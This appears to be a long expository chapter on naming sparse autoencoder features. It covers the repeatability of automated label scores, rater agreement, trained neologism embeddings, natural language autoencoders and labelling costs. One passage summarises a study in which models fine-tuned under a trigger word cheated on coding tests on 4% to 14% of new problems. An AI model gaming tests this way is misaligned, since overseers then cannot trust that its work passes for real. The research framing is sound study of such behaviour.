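Automated scores let researchers study repeatability on a larger scale. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) asked how much a label's score depends on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and each comparison included roughly 100 to 270 features. A language model wrote the labels and Gemini Flash scored them.

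They varied five things separately:

- **Corpus.** The texts came from the Pile (a mixed collection), from general web pages, from Wikipedia or from computer code.
- **Draw.** Each of five runs used ten examples chosen at random from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly.
- **Explainer.** Either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the label.
- **Paraphrase.** The scorer saw the original label or one of three rewordings.
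- **Architecture.** The features came from one of three types of SAE.

They calculated four scores. Besides detection and fuzzing, they used simulation, which is the correlation between predicted and actual activation strengths, and purity, which measures whether the strongest activations fall on texts that fit the label. This table shows how the variation in each score divided among the five sources, in percent:

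| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
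| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

(The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for some of these, such as 59% instead of 50% for draws in simulation on Pythia.)

The four choices of method together far outweighed the type of SAE, so van der Ben and colleagues warn against comparing SAEs by label scores from different papers. Each row adds up to about 100%, so the shares show only how the variation divides after stable differences between features are left out. The type of SAE also isn't always negligible. On Apertus, one type had an average detection score of 0.70 and the other two had 0.62.

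The ICCs show whether the same features scored well each time. Here the features are the items, and the different runs take the place of raters. Van der Ben and colleagues count 0.75 or more as good and less than 0.50 as poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia and then for Apertus:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
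| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection scores agreed well when a different model wrote the label, but very poorly when the examples changed. The two explainers had seen the same ten texts, so an unusual selection would have affected both in the same way. Human labellers who study the same examples could agree for the same reason.

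Low agreement between corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently in code and in encyclopedia articles. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between the Pile and the general web pages, two corpora that are much more alike.

On Pythia, the ten features with the highest detection scores in one draw shared an average of fewer than one feature with the top ten in another draw. When only the wording changed, about nine of the ten stayed the same. Choosing the best-described features for a lexicon from a single draw is therefore largely a matter of chance.

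Much of this instability probably comes from short tests. Each detection test used ten activating texts and ten others, so one changed answer moved the score by 0.05. On Pythia, the standard deviation between features within a draw was also only 0.05 to 0.06, which means that a single answer could erase a typical difference between two features. Averaging several draws would help. If one draw has an ICC of $r$, the average of $m$ comparable draws has a reliability of

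$$R_m = \frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

For detection, reaching 0.75 would take 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus.

The negative ICCs for simulation need more caution. Average simulation scores on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. An average over more than 200 features should barely change if only the random selection of examples differs. On Apertus the averages covered a similar range, and the five draws ranked in the same order. Something other than chance probably differed between the runs. Average detection scores stayed within 0.02 of one another on each model, so the low ICCs for detection don't have this problem.

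### Why similar labels can have different scores

Van der Ben and colleagues found that labels stayed similar even when their scores changed a great deal. Comparing labels would take less work than repeating the tests, but it could miss these changes. One Pythia feature received exactly the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", in three of the five draws. Its simulation scores for those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while its detection score was 0.65 each time. Since the wording was identical, the difference in simulation scores must come from the test.

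The similarity measure, which compares numerical representations of two labels, also distinguishes poorly between labels. The average similarity was 0.89 between draws on Pythia and 0.94 between paraphrases, but four labels for one Apertus feature still averaged 0.81, even though they mentioned headings, the ends of phrases, passive constructions and assembly code. A value in the 0.80s is therefore weak evidence that two labels mean the same thing.

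Human labellers' wording is no better a guide, so organisers should measure agreement on the texts to which people apply a term.

### Comparing separate panels

A vocabulary should also work for people who didn't help to create it. Food scientists have tested something close to this with Cheddar. In *Comparison of Differences between Lexicons for Descriptive Analysis of Cheddar Cheese Flavour* (Drake, Yates and colleagues, 2005), trained panels in Ireland, New Zealand and the United States described the same cheeses, each using its own lexicon. The panels distinguished the cheeses in broadly comparable ways despite using different terms.

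This suggests that trained groups can notice similar differences without having worked together. It doesn't show that a term means the same thing in all three countries, because the comparison covers only the overall pattern of differences between cheeses. For a shared vocabulary of features, a second group must also apply each name to the same texts as the first group after reading the entry and studying its reference set. To test this, organisers can train two groups separately and compare the alpha within each group with the average kappa between labellers from different groups.

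Language models can also disagree with one another. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rejudge 250 features that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already judged, using the same evidence and rules. The two models agreed on 80.4% of decisions about whether a stated relation between input and output was good enough. At least 80% of the features had passed with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If both models had passed exactly 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.39. The actual kappa depends on how many features GPT-5.6 Sol passed, which the paper doesn't report. A second model is a useful check on the first, but raw agreement can overstate how well they agree.

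### Agreement on a wrong answer

Labellers can agree perfectly on a label that doesn't fit. Suppose a feature responds to plural nouns in mathematics and is active on 10 of 100 texts. Two labellers believe it responds to all plural nouns, and both mark the same 40 texts, including those 10. Their kappa with each other is 1, but only a quarter of the texts they marked activate the feature.

Organisers can treat the feature's activity as another set of answers and calculate kappa between it and each labeller. In this case, a labeller's answers match the feature's activity on 70 of the 100 texts, and chance agreement is 58%, so kappa is only 0.29. Vague labels are especially likely to produce such a result, because people can easily apply them consistently. Vagueness also leads to descriptive collisions.

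Labellers may also agree because they make the same errors. Suppose two labellers judge 200 texts and each is wrong about 40. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 136 texts. If they actually agree on 190, they must have made 35 of their 40 errors on the same texts. Some texts may be hard, but so much overlap suggests that the labellers share a mistaken idea of the feature, perhaps from their training or examples. People who know the same field may also bring the same assumption, which is a reason to be cautious about agreement between co-authors.

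A label can match human judgments for the wrong reason. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared SAE features for images with attributes that people had marked, such as a bird's striped belly. A feature may be active on most images marked with this attribute because striped birds tend to appear against a certain background. So they built pairs of images that differed in only one attribute and checked whether the matching features switched on when it was added and off when it was removed. If adding stripes switched a feature on in 60 of 100 pairs and off in 5, its average response would be 0.55. A feature that responded only to the background would average close to zero.

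Klotz and colleagues found that larger dictionaries matched the human annotations better but tended to do worse on these controlled changes. A better match with human categories therefore did not guarantee that the features responded to the categories themselves.

### Testing predictions on new examples

A prediction test on unseen texts, like the one that ends a calibration course, checks accuracy as well as agreement. Liu and colleagues use an automated version. A language model reads the label and writes some prompts that should activate the feature and some closely related ones that shouldn't. If $A$ is the share of the first kind that do activate it and $B$ is the share of the second kind that don't, the score is their harmonic mean:

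$$S = \frac{2AB}{A + B}$$

This mean is low if either share is low. A label with $A = 1$ and $B = 0.2$ scores 0.33, although the ordinary average is 0.60. On 100 features, labels from Liu and colleagues' agent had average shares of 0.916 and 0.912, for a score of 0.914. Labels from an earlier agent, SAGE, had shares of 0.846 and 0.728, for a score of 0.783.

A test whose texts are all written from the label can miss other things the feature responds to. Suppose a feature responds to both algebra and cooking, but the label mentions only algebra. Every algebra prompt activates the feature and the related geometry prompts don't, so the label scores 1 even though no one tested a recipe. The test therefore also needs texts from many kinds of writing, chosen by the feature's activity before anyone looks at the label. Liu and colleagues also recalculate the threshold for "active" for each new description.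 In a test of people, organisers should set that threshold in advance, because recalculating it for each label could raise a poor label's score.

On yes-or-no questions, labellers who predict accurately must also agree with each other. If two labellers are each wrong about no more than 10 of 200 texts, they can disagree about no more than 20, so they agree on at least 90%. But labellers can agree without being accurate, as the two with a kappa of 1 showed. Organisers should therefore look at accuracy first and, if it is low, use agreement to find out why. Inaccurate labellers who agree probably need a better definition, while those who disagree may need more training, or people may be unable to learn the feature.

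The model's activations can't settle some questions about a feature, such as whether tourism and Malibu are the same concept, or whether two features are similar enough to share a parent term. Agreement between people is the main evidence for these judgments. The kappa of 0.58 in Liu and colleagues' study suggests that even experienced researchers need clearer definitions before they can rely on that agreement.

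## Teaching the new word to the model

An invented name is new to the model, even if labellers all apply it to the same texts. The model splits a word like "dorvel" into familiar pieces, which may suggest an unrelated meaning or none. People can define the word in every prompt or train the model to understand it.

### Training a single embedding

A model looks up each token in a table of embeddings, the lists of numbers from which it starts processing a text. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a new token to this table and trained only its embedding. The rest of the model stayed frozen, so it behaved as before whenever the new word was absent. The method has five steps:

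1. The researchers choose a concept, such as flattery, and collect ordinary questions.
2. A stronger model answers each question in a way that shows the concept. This is the chosen answer. The rejected answer is one that the frozen model would normally give.
3. The researchers add a request to each question, such as "Give me a dorvel answer", with the new token in place of "dorvel".
4. They start the new embedding as a copy of the embedding for an unrelated word, such as "single".
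5. They adjust the embedding until the request makes the chosen answers more likely.

No training example contains a definition, so the embedding can acquire a meaning only from the answers that follow the word.

Write $x$ for a question with the request attached, $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one. Let $p$ be the model's probability for an answer with the current embedding $E_w$, and $p_0$ its probability before training. The best embedding minimises the average of

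$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_c \mid x)}{p(y_r \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_0(y_c \mid x)}{p_0(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right) - \log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_c \mid x)}{p_0(y_c \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to a change. The first term falls when the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. The second falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely than it was at the start. (The minus sign inside the first term follows Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, who repeated the method on another model. The original paper prints a plus, apparently by mistake.)

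With $\beta = 0.2$, the loss starts at 1.39. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 10 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5, the loss drops to about 0.18. If training instead lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 5 and the rejected answer's by 20, the gap between them grows by the same amount, but the loss only drops to 1.36. The second term therefore prevents training from succeeding merely by making the usual answer unlikely.

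Hewitt and colleagues tested new words for seven simple concepts on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. They trained each word on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 new questions. They scored each word by how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training data it closed. For instance, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the "single sentence" concept averaged 1.2. A word that brought the average down to 2 sentences would close 98% of the gap. On average, the seven words closed 92%.

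Park and colleagues trained two words on Mistral 7B, each with an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Their word for answers under 50 words closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for plain English instructions. Their word for answers suited to young children closed 69.2%, compared with 85.7% for plain English instructions. A trained word may therefore add little control when people can already describe the concept.

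A stronger reason to want a word is that it can be combined with other words. Hewitt and colleagues report that Gemma handled combinations and negations of the new words quite well, especially when training had used more varied requests. In the Mistral experiment, asking for shortness and suitability for children together still closed 84.5% of the gap for shortness but only 23.4% for suitability.

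### Asking the model what the word means

Although the training data contained no definitions, Gemma could often describe a new word when asked. Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalization. They asked the model for synonyms and put twelve open questions to it, such as what kind of response the word describes. They wrote the opening words of each reply so that the model would continue with a description. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then condensed the twelve replies into one instruction.

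A fluent description may still be wrong, so the researchers used plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the description or synonym and measured whether the model's behaviour changed in the same way. The table shows how much of the gap each version closed.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
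| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

(Figures above 100% mean that the model went further than the training data.)

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the words themselves, although Gemini's editing may have helped. The first synonyms did much worse, and their average depends heavily on "statement," which closed 86% of the gap for single-sentence answers, while the other six averaged only 15%.

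A description can pass the plug-in test without meaning the same as the word. The description for wrong answers included instructions to reply with a random word or a string of characters. A judge model rated the resulting answers about 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, while the training answers had averaged 7.6. Random characters are a wrong answer, but someone who read that description would have a poor idea of what the training examples were like. The test measures only one quality of the answers, so it can miss differences in others. A stricter version would also check whether a judge could distinguish answers produced with the description from answers produced with the word.

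The synonyms may also reflect the word that training started from. The embedding for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The embedding for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "single". Researchers could check for this by training the same concept from several starting words and keeping only the synonyms that recur.

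### The "lack" answer

The synonym "lack" led to the plug-in test. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a word for single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. The list included "absence", "no" and "lack". According to the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, they thought "lack" was a failure because they had hoped for something like "short" or "concise". Then they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions.

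Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65% of the gap. Its tiramisu recipe became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The request also shortened replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. According to the blog post, asking Gemma outright for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone, so in this respect "lack" described the trained word better than the researchers' own phrase did.

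Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they look odd to people but reliably change what a model does. A strange request alone doesn't produce this effect, since "record", another of Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word, closed none of the gap. But the transfer to Gemini is a single informal result, and Gemini comes from the same company as Gemma. The researchers also didn't ask people what they would expect from a "lack answer", and some might guess that it leaves things out.

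In a shared vocabulary, a machine-only synonym could do more harm than an unknown word. A reader who sees "dorvel" knows to look it up, but one who sees "lack" as the name of a feature will probably expect missing information or an admission of ignorance. The model would respond to the same word with brief answers, and nothing would signal the mismatch. A lexicon entry could list "lack" as a prompt that works on certain models without using it as the feature's name.

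### Recognising a concept and naming it

Hewitt and colleagues let the new words appear only in prompts, so the model could respond to a word but never produce it. Park and colleagues allowed the model to produce their new tokens. When they asked Mistral about the word for child-friendly answers, it occasionally made up words such as "Poornessily". They suspect that these were attempts to produce the new token, which had never appeared in the answers Mistral was trained on.

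To write a token, a model compares its final activations with a separate list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's output row. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained both an embedding and an output row for each new word. They used about a thousand pairs of answers to the same request, one with a trait and one without it. Besides asking for answers with the trait, the training prompts asked the model to do five things:

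- name the distinctive behaviour in a text
- decide whether a text contains the trait
- choose which of two texts contains more of it
- choose a change that would remove it
- describe the behaviour in a sentence that uses the new word

They wanted to control bad behaviour, not build a vocabulary. They fine-tuned models on harmful examples labelled with the new word, so that the models would associate the harmful behaviour with the word, and then deleted the word so that users couldn't type it. But their measurements show how well a model can learn a new word.

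In a pilot with two smaller models, training with the question forms met the researchers' standard for recognising a trait in 17 of 18 runs, while training only with requests like "Give me a dorvel answer" failed in 11 of 12 cases. A word that makes a model produce a concept may therefore be of little use for labelling, which requires asking whether a text contains the concept.

The main experiments used three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. For every trait except harassment, the models were at least 93% accurate at both detecting the trait and comparing two texts. Naming the trait was harder. For reckless sports advice, bad financial advice and a form of cheating on coding tests, the Qwen and OLMo models produced the right word 69% to 100% of the time. Gemma did so only 44% to 65% of the time for the two kinds of advice.

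Africa and Holmes also asked each model 90 times what the word for reckless sports advice meant. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", though it sometimes gave "risky" or "careless". Gemma's was "understand". OLMo's two most common answers were "entity" and "object". It also gave these two most often for an untrained copy of "thing", the word from which training had started. Gemma and OLMo could therefore recognise the trait in new texts even though they described the word in unrelated terms. Self-verbalization can suggest a definition, but establishing what a word means to a model requires testing it on new texts.

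Those texts need to include near misses. The harassment pairs matched a toxic reply with a polite rewrite, so the two also differed in general tone, and Africa and Holmes suspect that the words never separated harassment from tone. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that two versions of a word are interchangeable. For the coding trait, they trained several words on Qwen in the same way, with accuracies of 90% to 98%. When they fine-tuned a model with each word as the label, it still cheated on 4% to 14% of new problems, depending on the word. A laboratory that publishes a trained word should therefore publish its embedding, since repeating the training may produce a word that behaves differently.

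### Defining the word in a prompt

An embedding works only in the model it was trained for, and people who use a commercial model usually can't add one. They have to type the name and explain it. Hewitt and colleagues tried this by putting ten training examples in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro then used the word quite well, but Gemma-3-4B did much worse than it had with a trained embedding. So a capable model may need only a lexicon entry and its reference texts.

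What a model already associates with the name could affect whether it follows the entry. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, tested this indirectly with recent Korean coinages. One of them, meaning a sudden awkward silence, takes a syllable from each of three existing words. The models had to choose how each word was formed, for example by blending or abbreviation, given either the word alone or the word with a correct definition.

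| Words (13 commercial models) | Word alone | With the definition | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older than the model's training data ends | 53.9% | 57.2% | 3.3 points |
| Newer | 48.5% | 59.3% | 10.8 points |

The definition helped much less with older words, which might already have been in the models' training data. Kim and colleagues conclude that even a correct definition does little to change how a model already analyzes a familiar word. If the same holds for meaning, "dorvel" would be a safer name than "bridge_M", because the model would keep interpreting "bridge_M" as "bridge".

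But the evidence for this is weak. The task tested how a word was formed rather than what it means. The models could already define 35% of the older words without help but only 11% of the newer ones, so definitions could help less with the older words. Anyone choosing between names can test this directly by giving a model the same definition under "bridge_M" and "dorvel" and comparing its errors on near misses.

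Researchers also cannot count on models to pick up a name from published papers. In a comparison of five models, each could define only 13% to 30% of the Korean words from the last year of its training data. Adding one sentence that used the word raised the commercial models' success at defining newer words from 11% to 31%.

### Whether a word can name an internal feature

People had chosen nearly all the concepts in these experiments and could describe them. Each concept was defined by a set of answers, and none of the researchers trained a word on the activating examples of an SAE feature. The closest case is a word that Hewitt and colleagues called "likely", which stood for answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. This definition comes from a model's own calculations, and nobody had to say what such answers have in common.

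They trained "likely" on Gemma together with words for short answers and for answers with more numbers. When asked for a likely answer, Gemma succeeded 67% of the time. Five examples in the prompt, without a trained word, achieved only 28%. The details make the success less clear:

| Request, using the trained words | Short | Numerical | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 74% | 33% | 72% |
| Likely | 63% | 29% | 67% |
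| Numerical | 5% | 97% | 10% |
| Numerical and likely | 4% | 77% | 24% |

Asking for a short answer produced a likely one slightly more often than asking for a likely answer did, so much of the new word's meaning may have been "short". Hewitt and colleagues point out that "short" can't be its whole meaning, because adding "likely" to "numerical" didn't make more answers short. Adding it raised the share of likely answers from 10% to 24%, but it also cut the share of numerical answers from 97% to 77%, so some or all of the gain could have come from leaving out numbers. The experiment shows that a new word can come to mean something correlated with a machine-defined property, but not that it can come to mean the property itself.

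Researchers could plausibly train a word for an SAE feature in two ways. To capture the feature's effect on output, they could amplify the feature while the model answers questions, then use those answers as the chosen ones and the model's ordinary answers as the rejected ones. To capture what activates the feature, they could use Africa and Holmes's recognition and naming questions with texts that activate it and near misses. The two methods could produce words with different meanings, because many features respond to one thing and promote another, as with the feature that responded to tourism and promoted "Malibu".

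Researchers can directly measure whether a word for a feature has the right meaning, which they can't do with a word for flattery. They could ask the model for "dorvel" texts and compare how often these activate the feature and its near neighbours. They should also train a second word on texts written from the best existing description of the feature. If that word does equally well, the feature didn't need a new name.

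### Translating activations into ordinary language

Another approach does without fixed names and has a language model describe the activations in free text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models to do this. A verbalizer receives the activations $h$ at one token and writes a description $z$. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training makes the average error small:

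$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

Here $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. Both parts begin as copies of the model under study. Without preliminary training, the verbalizer produced nonsense, because it had never received activations from a middle layer in place of an embedding. So researchers probably can't create a word for a feature just by pasting its direction into the embedding table. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries of the model's input text. After full training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

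The descriptions can reveal something real about the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and according to the description, it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The rhyme changed about half the time.

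But a natural language autoencoder describes everything active at one token, not a single feature, and may word the same concept differently each time. It is also limited to existing words. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a concept to the activations and tested whether the descriptions mentioned it. All 58 concepts they used had English names, so the test can't show what a verbalizer would write about a feature that has none.

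The descriptions also contain many invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes.

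Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in four publicly released autoencoders. They had a language model split each description into claims and compare them with the source text. The text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. These figures overstate how much was invented, because a true statement about what the model was planning would also count as unsupported. The descriptions were still informative, since a judge who had only the description could pick the real continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

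In Lek and colleagues' training runs, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The training objective rewards any text that helps recover the activations, whether or not it is true. It also fails to reward some useful information. Suppose the activations could point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly says "horizontal". Left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor can't make a better single guess than before, and the description earns no reward. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activations. Ruling out up and down now helps it remove the noise, so the description earns a reward. Across three models, this reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, so most claims were still unsupported.

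Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly by having a language model check the descriptions' claims. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague. For an announcement by a university's Korean language programme, the ordinary autoencoder wrongly named two universities, while the one trained for accuracy throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university. This description is less likely to be wrong, but it would fit thousands of other texts, just as "plural nouns" fits many features.

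## The whole procedure applied to one feature, and its cost

This example and all its numbers are invented. A team is studying how a language model explains quantities. In an SAE with 16,384 features, they find that feature 4117 is active on "pitches" in "The reserve covers 40 hectares, about 56 football pitches" and on "bus" in "It weighs 12 tonnes, as much as a double-decker bus". It is inactive on unit conversions such as "40 hectares, about 99 acres". The team expects to mention this feature often, so they want a name for it.

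### From discovery to entry

The team sets every pass mark before collecting any results.

| Step | Result | Pass mark | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Matches in all five SAEs trained with new seeds, with a lowest cosine of 0.94 | Matches in four, at 0.7 | Continue |
| Best existing phrase, up to three words | "Everyday comparison" lets people pick the right text in 74% of near-neighbour pairs, while ten examples let them pick it in 91% | A phrase that reaches 85% ends the search | Consider a new name |
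| Independent descriptions | Four of five labellers' descriptions fit almost the same texts, but "journalistic colour" doesn't | Three of five | Merge the four into one definition |
| Provisional name | 13 of 20 newcomers think "thingcount" means an inventory | At most 5 share a wrong guess | Use "dorvel" instead |
| Reference set | The definition is at least 90% accurate in the three stronger quartiles of activation and 68% accurate in the weakest | 85% in each quartile | Limit the name to activations above 12% of the maximum |
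| Calibration | Seven of eight labellers pass | 32 of 40 texts | The seven continue |
| Agreement | Alpha is 0.76 on 200 new texts | 0.70 | Continue |
| New examples | Twenty newcomers who have only the entry are right 89% of the time | 85% | Publish |

The feature came closest to rejection at the second step. When the wrong answers were random texts, "everyday comparison" was right 97% of the time, so a team that ran only this test would have kept the phrase and stopped. The phrase failed because it also covers "as big as a house", which activates a neighbouring feature.

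The finished entry looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name and version | dorvel, 1.0 |
| Parent term | Comparison |
| Definition | A measured amount restated as one or more familiar things |
| How to judge | Read the whole sentence, find the familiar thing, and check that a measurement comes before it |
| Activating references | "The reserve covers 40 hectares, about 56 football pitches" = 92% of maximum; "It weighs 12 tonnes, as much as a double-decker bus" = 61%; "The tank holds 300 litres, enough for two baths" = 34% |
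| Near misses | "The reserve covers 40 hectares, about 99 acres"; "The reserve is as big as a small town"; "The reserve has 56 football pitches" |
| Known exceptions | Restated prices, such as "90 dollars, about a week's groceries" |
| Lower limit | 12% of maximum; weaker activations show no clear pattern |
| Effect when amplified | The model mentions buses and swimming pools even when the text contains no measurement |
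| Source | Model, layer, SAE file, feature 4117, encoder and decoder vectors |
| Evidence | Five of five seeds; alpha 0.76; 89% on new examples |
| Rejected names | "Everyday comparison" (too broad), "thingcount" (misleading) |

English can express this concept in ten words. "Dorvel" only saves people from repeating them, so its value depends on how often people need to mention the concept.

### An experiment that could count against new names

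The newcomers' score of 89% shows that people can use the entry, but not that the name helped. They might have done just as well with the references and a catalogue number. An experiment with three groups could test whether the name makes a difference.

Suppose 120 new labellers each learn twelve features that have passed the earlier steps. Forty get a coined name for each feature, with its definition and reference texts. Another forty get only the best ordinary phrase. The last forty get an identifier, such as 4117, with the same definition and reference texts as the first group. Everyone then reads pairs of new texts, one that activates the feature and one that activates a near neighbour, and picks the one that activates the feature. A week later they sort more new pairs, seeing only the name, phrase or identifier. The delay matters because a name is supposed to help people remember and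 discuss a concept, which an immediate test hardly measures.

A tie between names and identifiers on both tests would be the clearest evidence against coining names. The references would then account for all of the benefit, and researchers could go on using catalogue numbers. If the group with ordinary phrases did at least as well as the group with names, the references would be unnecessary too, at least for features like these. A tie on the first test would not be surprising, since redundant names didn't speed up learning when Kaicher repeated the alien experiment.

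A tie is informative only if the experiment is large enough to have detected a useful difference. If labellers' scores have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the 90% interval for the difference between two groups of 40 extends about

$$1.645 \times 8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{40}} \approx 2.9$$

points either side of the result. Two groups with equal averages would therefore rule out a benefit of 5 points. The calculation covers differences between people but not between features, so the organisers should also check whether a few well-chosen names account for any gain.

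If names work better than phrases, the references might be the reason, because the phrase group had none. A fourth group with both the phrase and the references would settle this. Sorting also doesn't test whether people can combine a name with other words, which was Hewitt and colleagues' strongest argument for new words.

### The cost of a panel

The coffee lexicon gives a rough idea of the labour involved. The panel that Chambers and colleagues used had five members and more than 50 hours of training, and the project produced 110 terms. If all five attended every session, the training took

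$$\frac{5 \times 50}{110} \approx 2.3$$

person-hours per term. At that rate, 100,000 features would take about 227,000 hours, or 126 years of full-time work for one person. This is a low estimate. Each panelist already had 120 hours of general training and at least 2,000 hours of testing experience, and the figure leaves out the researchers' own time.

An entry like the one for "dorvel" would probably take much longer than 2.3 hours. Eight labellers spending three hours each on practice and testing would take 24 hours, and the newcomers and the first descriptions could bring the total to about 50. At that rate, a team with 2,000 hours might finish only 40 entries, though a panel that worked on many features at once could share some of the effort between them.

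### Which features deserve a name

If "dorvel" takes ten minutes to learn and saves 20 seconds each time it replaces the definition, a reader has to use it 30 times to make up for the time spent learning it. After that, readers would have to use it another 9,000 times between them to make up for the 50 hours spent on the entry. Few features will come up that often. But a name that prevents one serious misunderstanding in a safety audit could be worth the work even if people rarely use it.

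The best candidates are therefore features that people already rely on for a decision. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained simple classifiers on SAE features to predict, before an AI agent acts, whether it needs an external tool and how risky the action is. They had a language model label only a few selected features. A classifier trained on the raw activations predicted better, but they preferred SAE features because reviewers can inspect which features led to a warning. That advantage depends on the labels being right, so these few features would justify more careful work than the rest of the dictionary. Coffee experts made a similar choice when they picked 11 of the 110 terms for screening new varieties.

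Existing vocabularies can narrow the search. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) compared 82,525 features from Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, with the terms in five biological databases. About 52% had a statistically significant link to at least one term, and some 39,000 had none. Some of those 39,000 may reflect technical quirks of the data, and others may match familiar ideas that the databases don't list, so the figure isn't a count of new concepts. A significant link doesn't guarantee that a term fits the feature well either, so the comparison is only a first filter.

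Another easy filter is to keep only the features that persist in larger dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that between 48% and 73% of the features in three dictionaries also appeared in larger ones, by the usual cosine standard of 0.7. This filter would remove about a quarter to a half of the candidates before anyone read a text.

Some features can't have one name that describes both what activates them and what they do. Liu and colleagues found one that responded to "progress" and related words but promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". Researchers who care mainly about the effect can call it "British spelling and usage", which is already a good name, and those who care about the trigger can call it "progress". A new word for the combination would suggest a connection between the trigger and the effect that nobody has found.

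### Language models as labellers

Language models have made drafting a label almost free. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. A person labelled only 35 features for the same project.

Careful labelling costs more. Liu and colleagues' agent, which tests and revises its own descriptions, used about 758,000 tokens per feature. At one dollar per million tokens, labelling 100,000 features would cost about $76,000, which is far cheaper than 227,000 hours of human work. After the agent had worked through 120 features and stored the revisions that succeeded, the share of unseen features that passed all its tests rose from 58% to 92%. Most of the gain came from the first 20 features.

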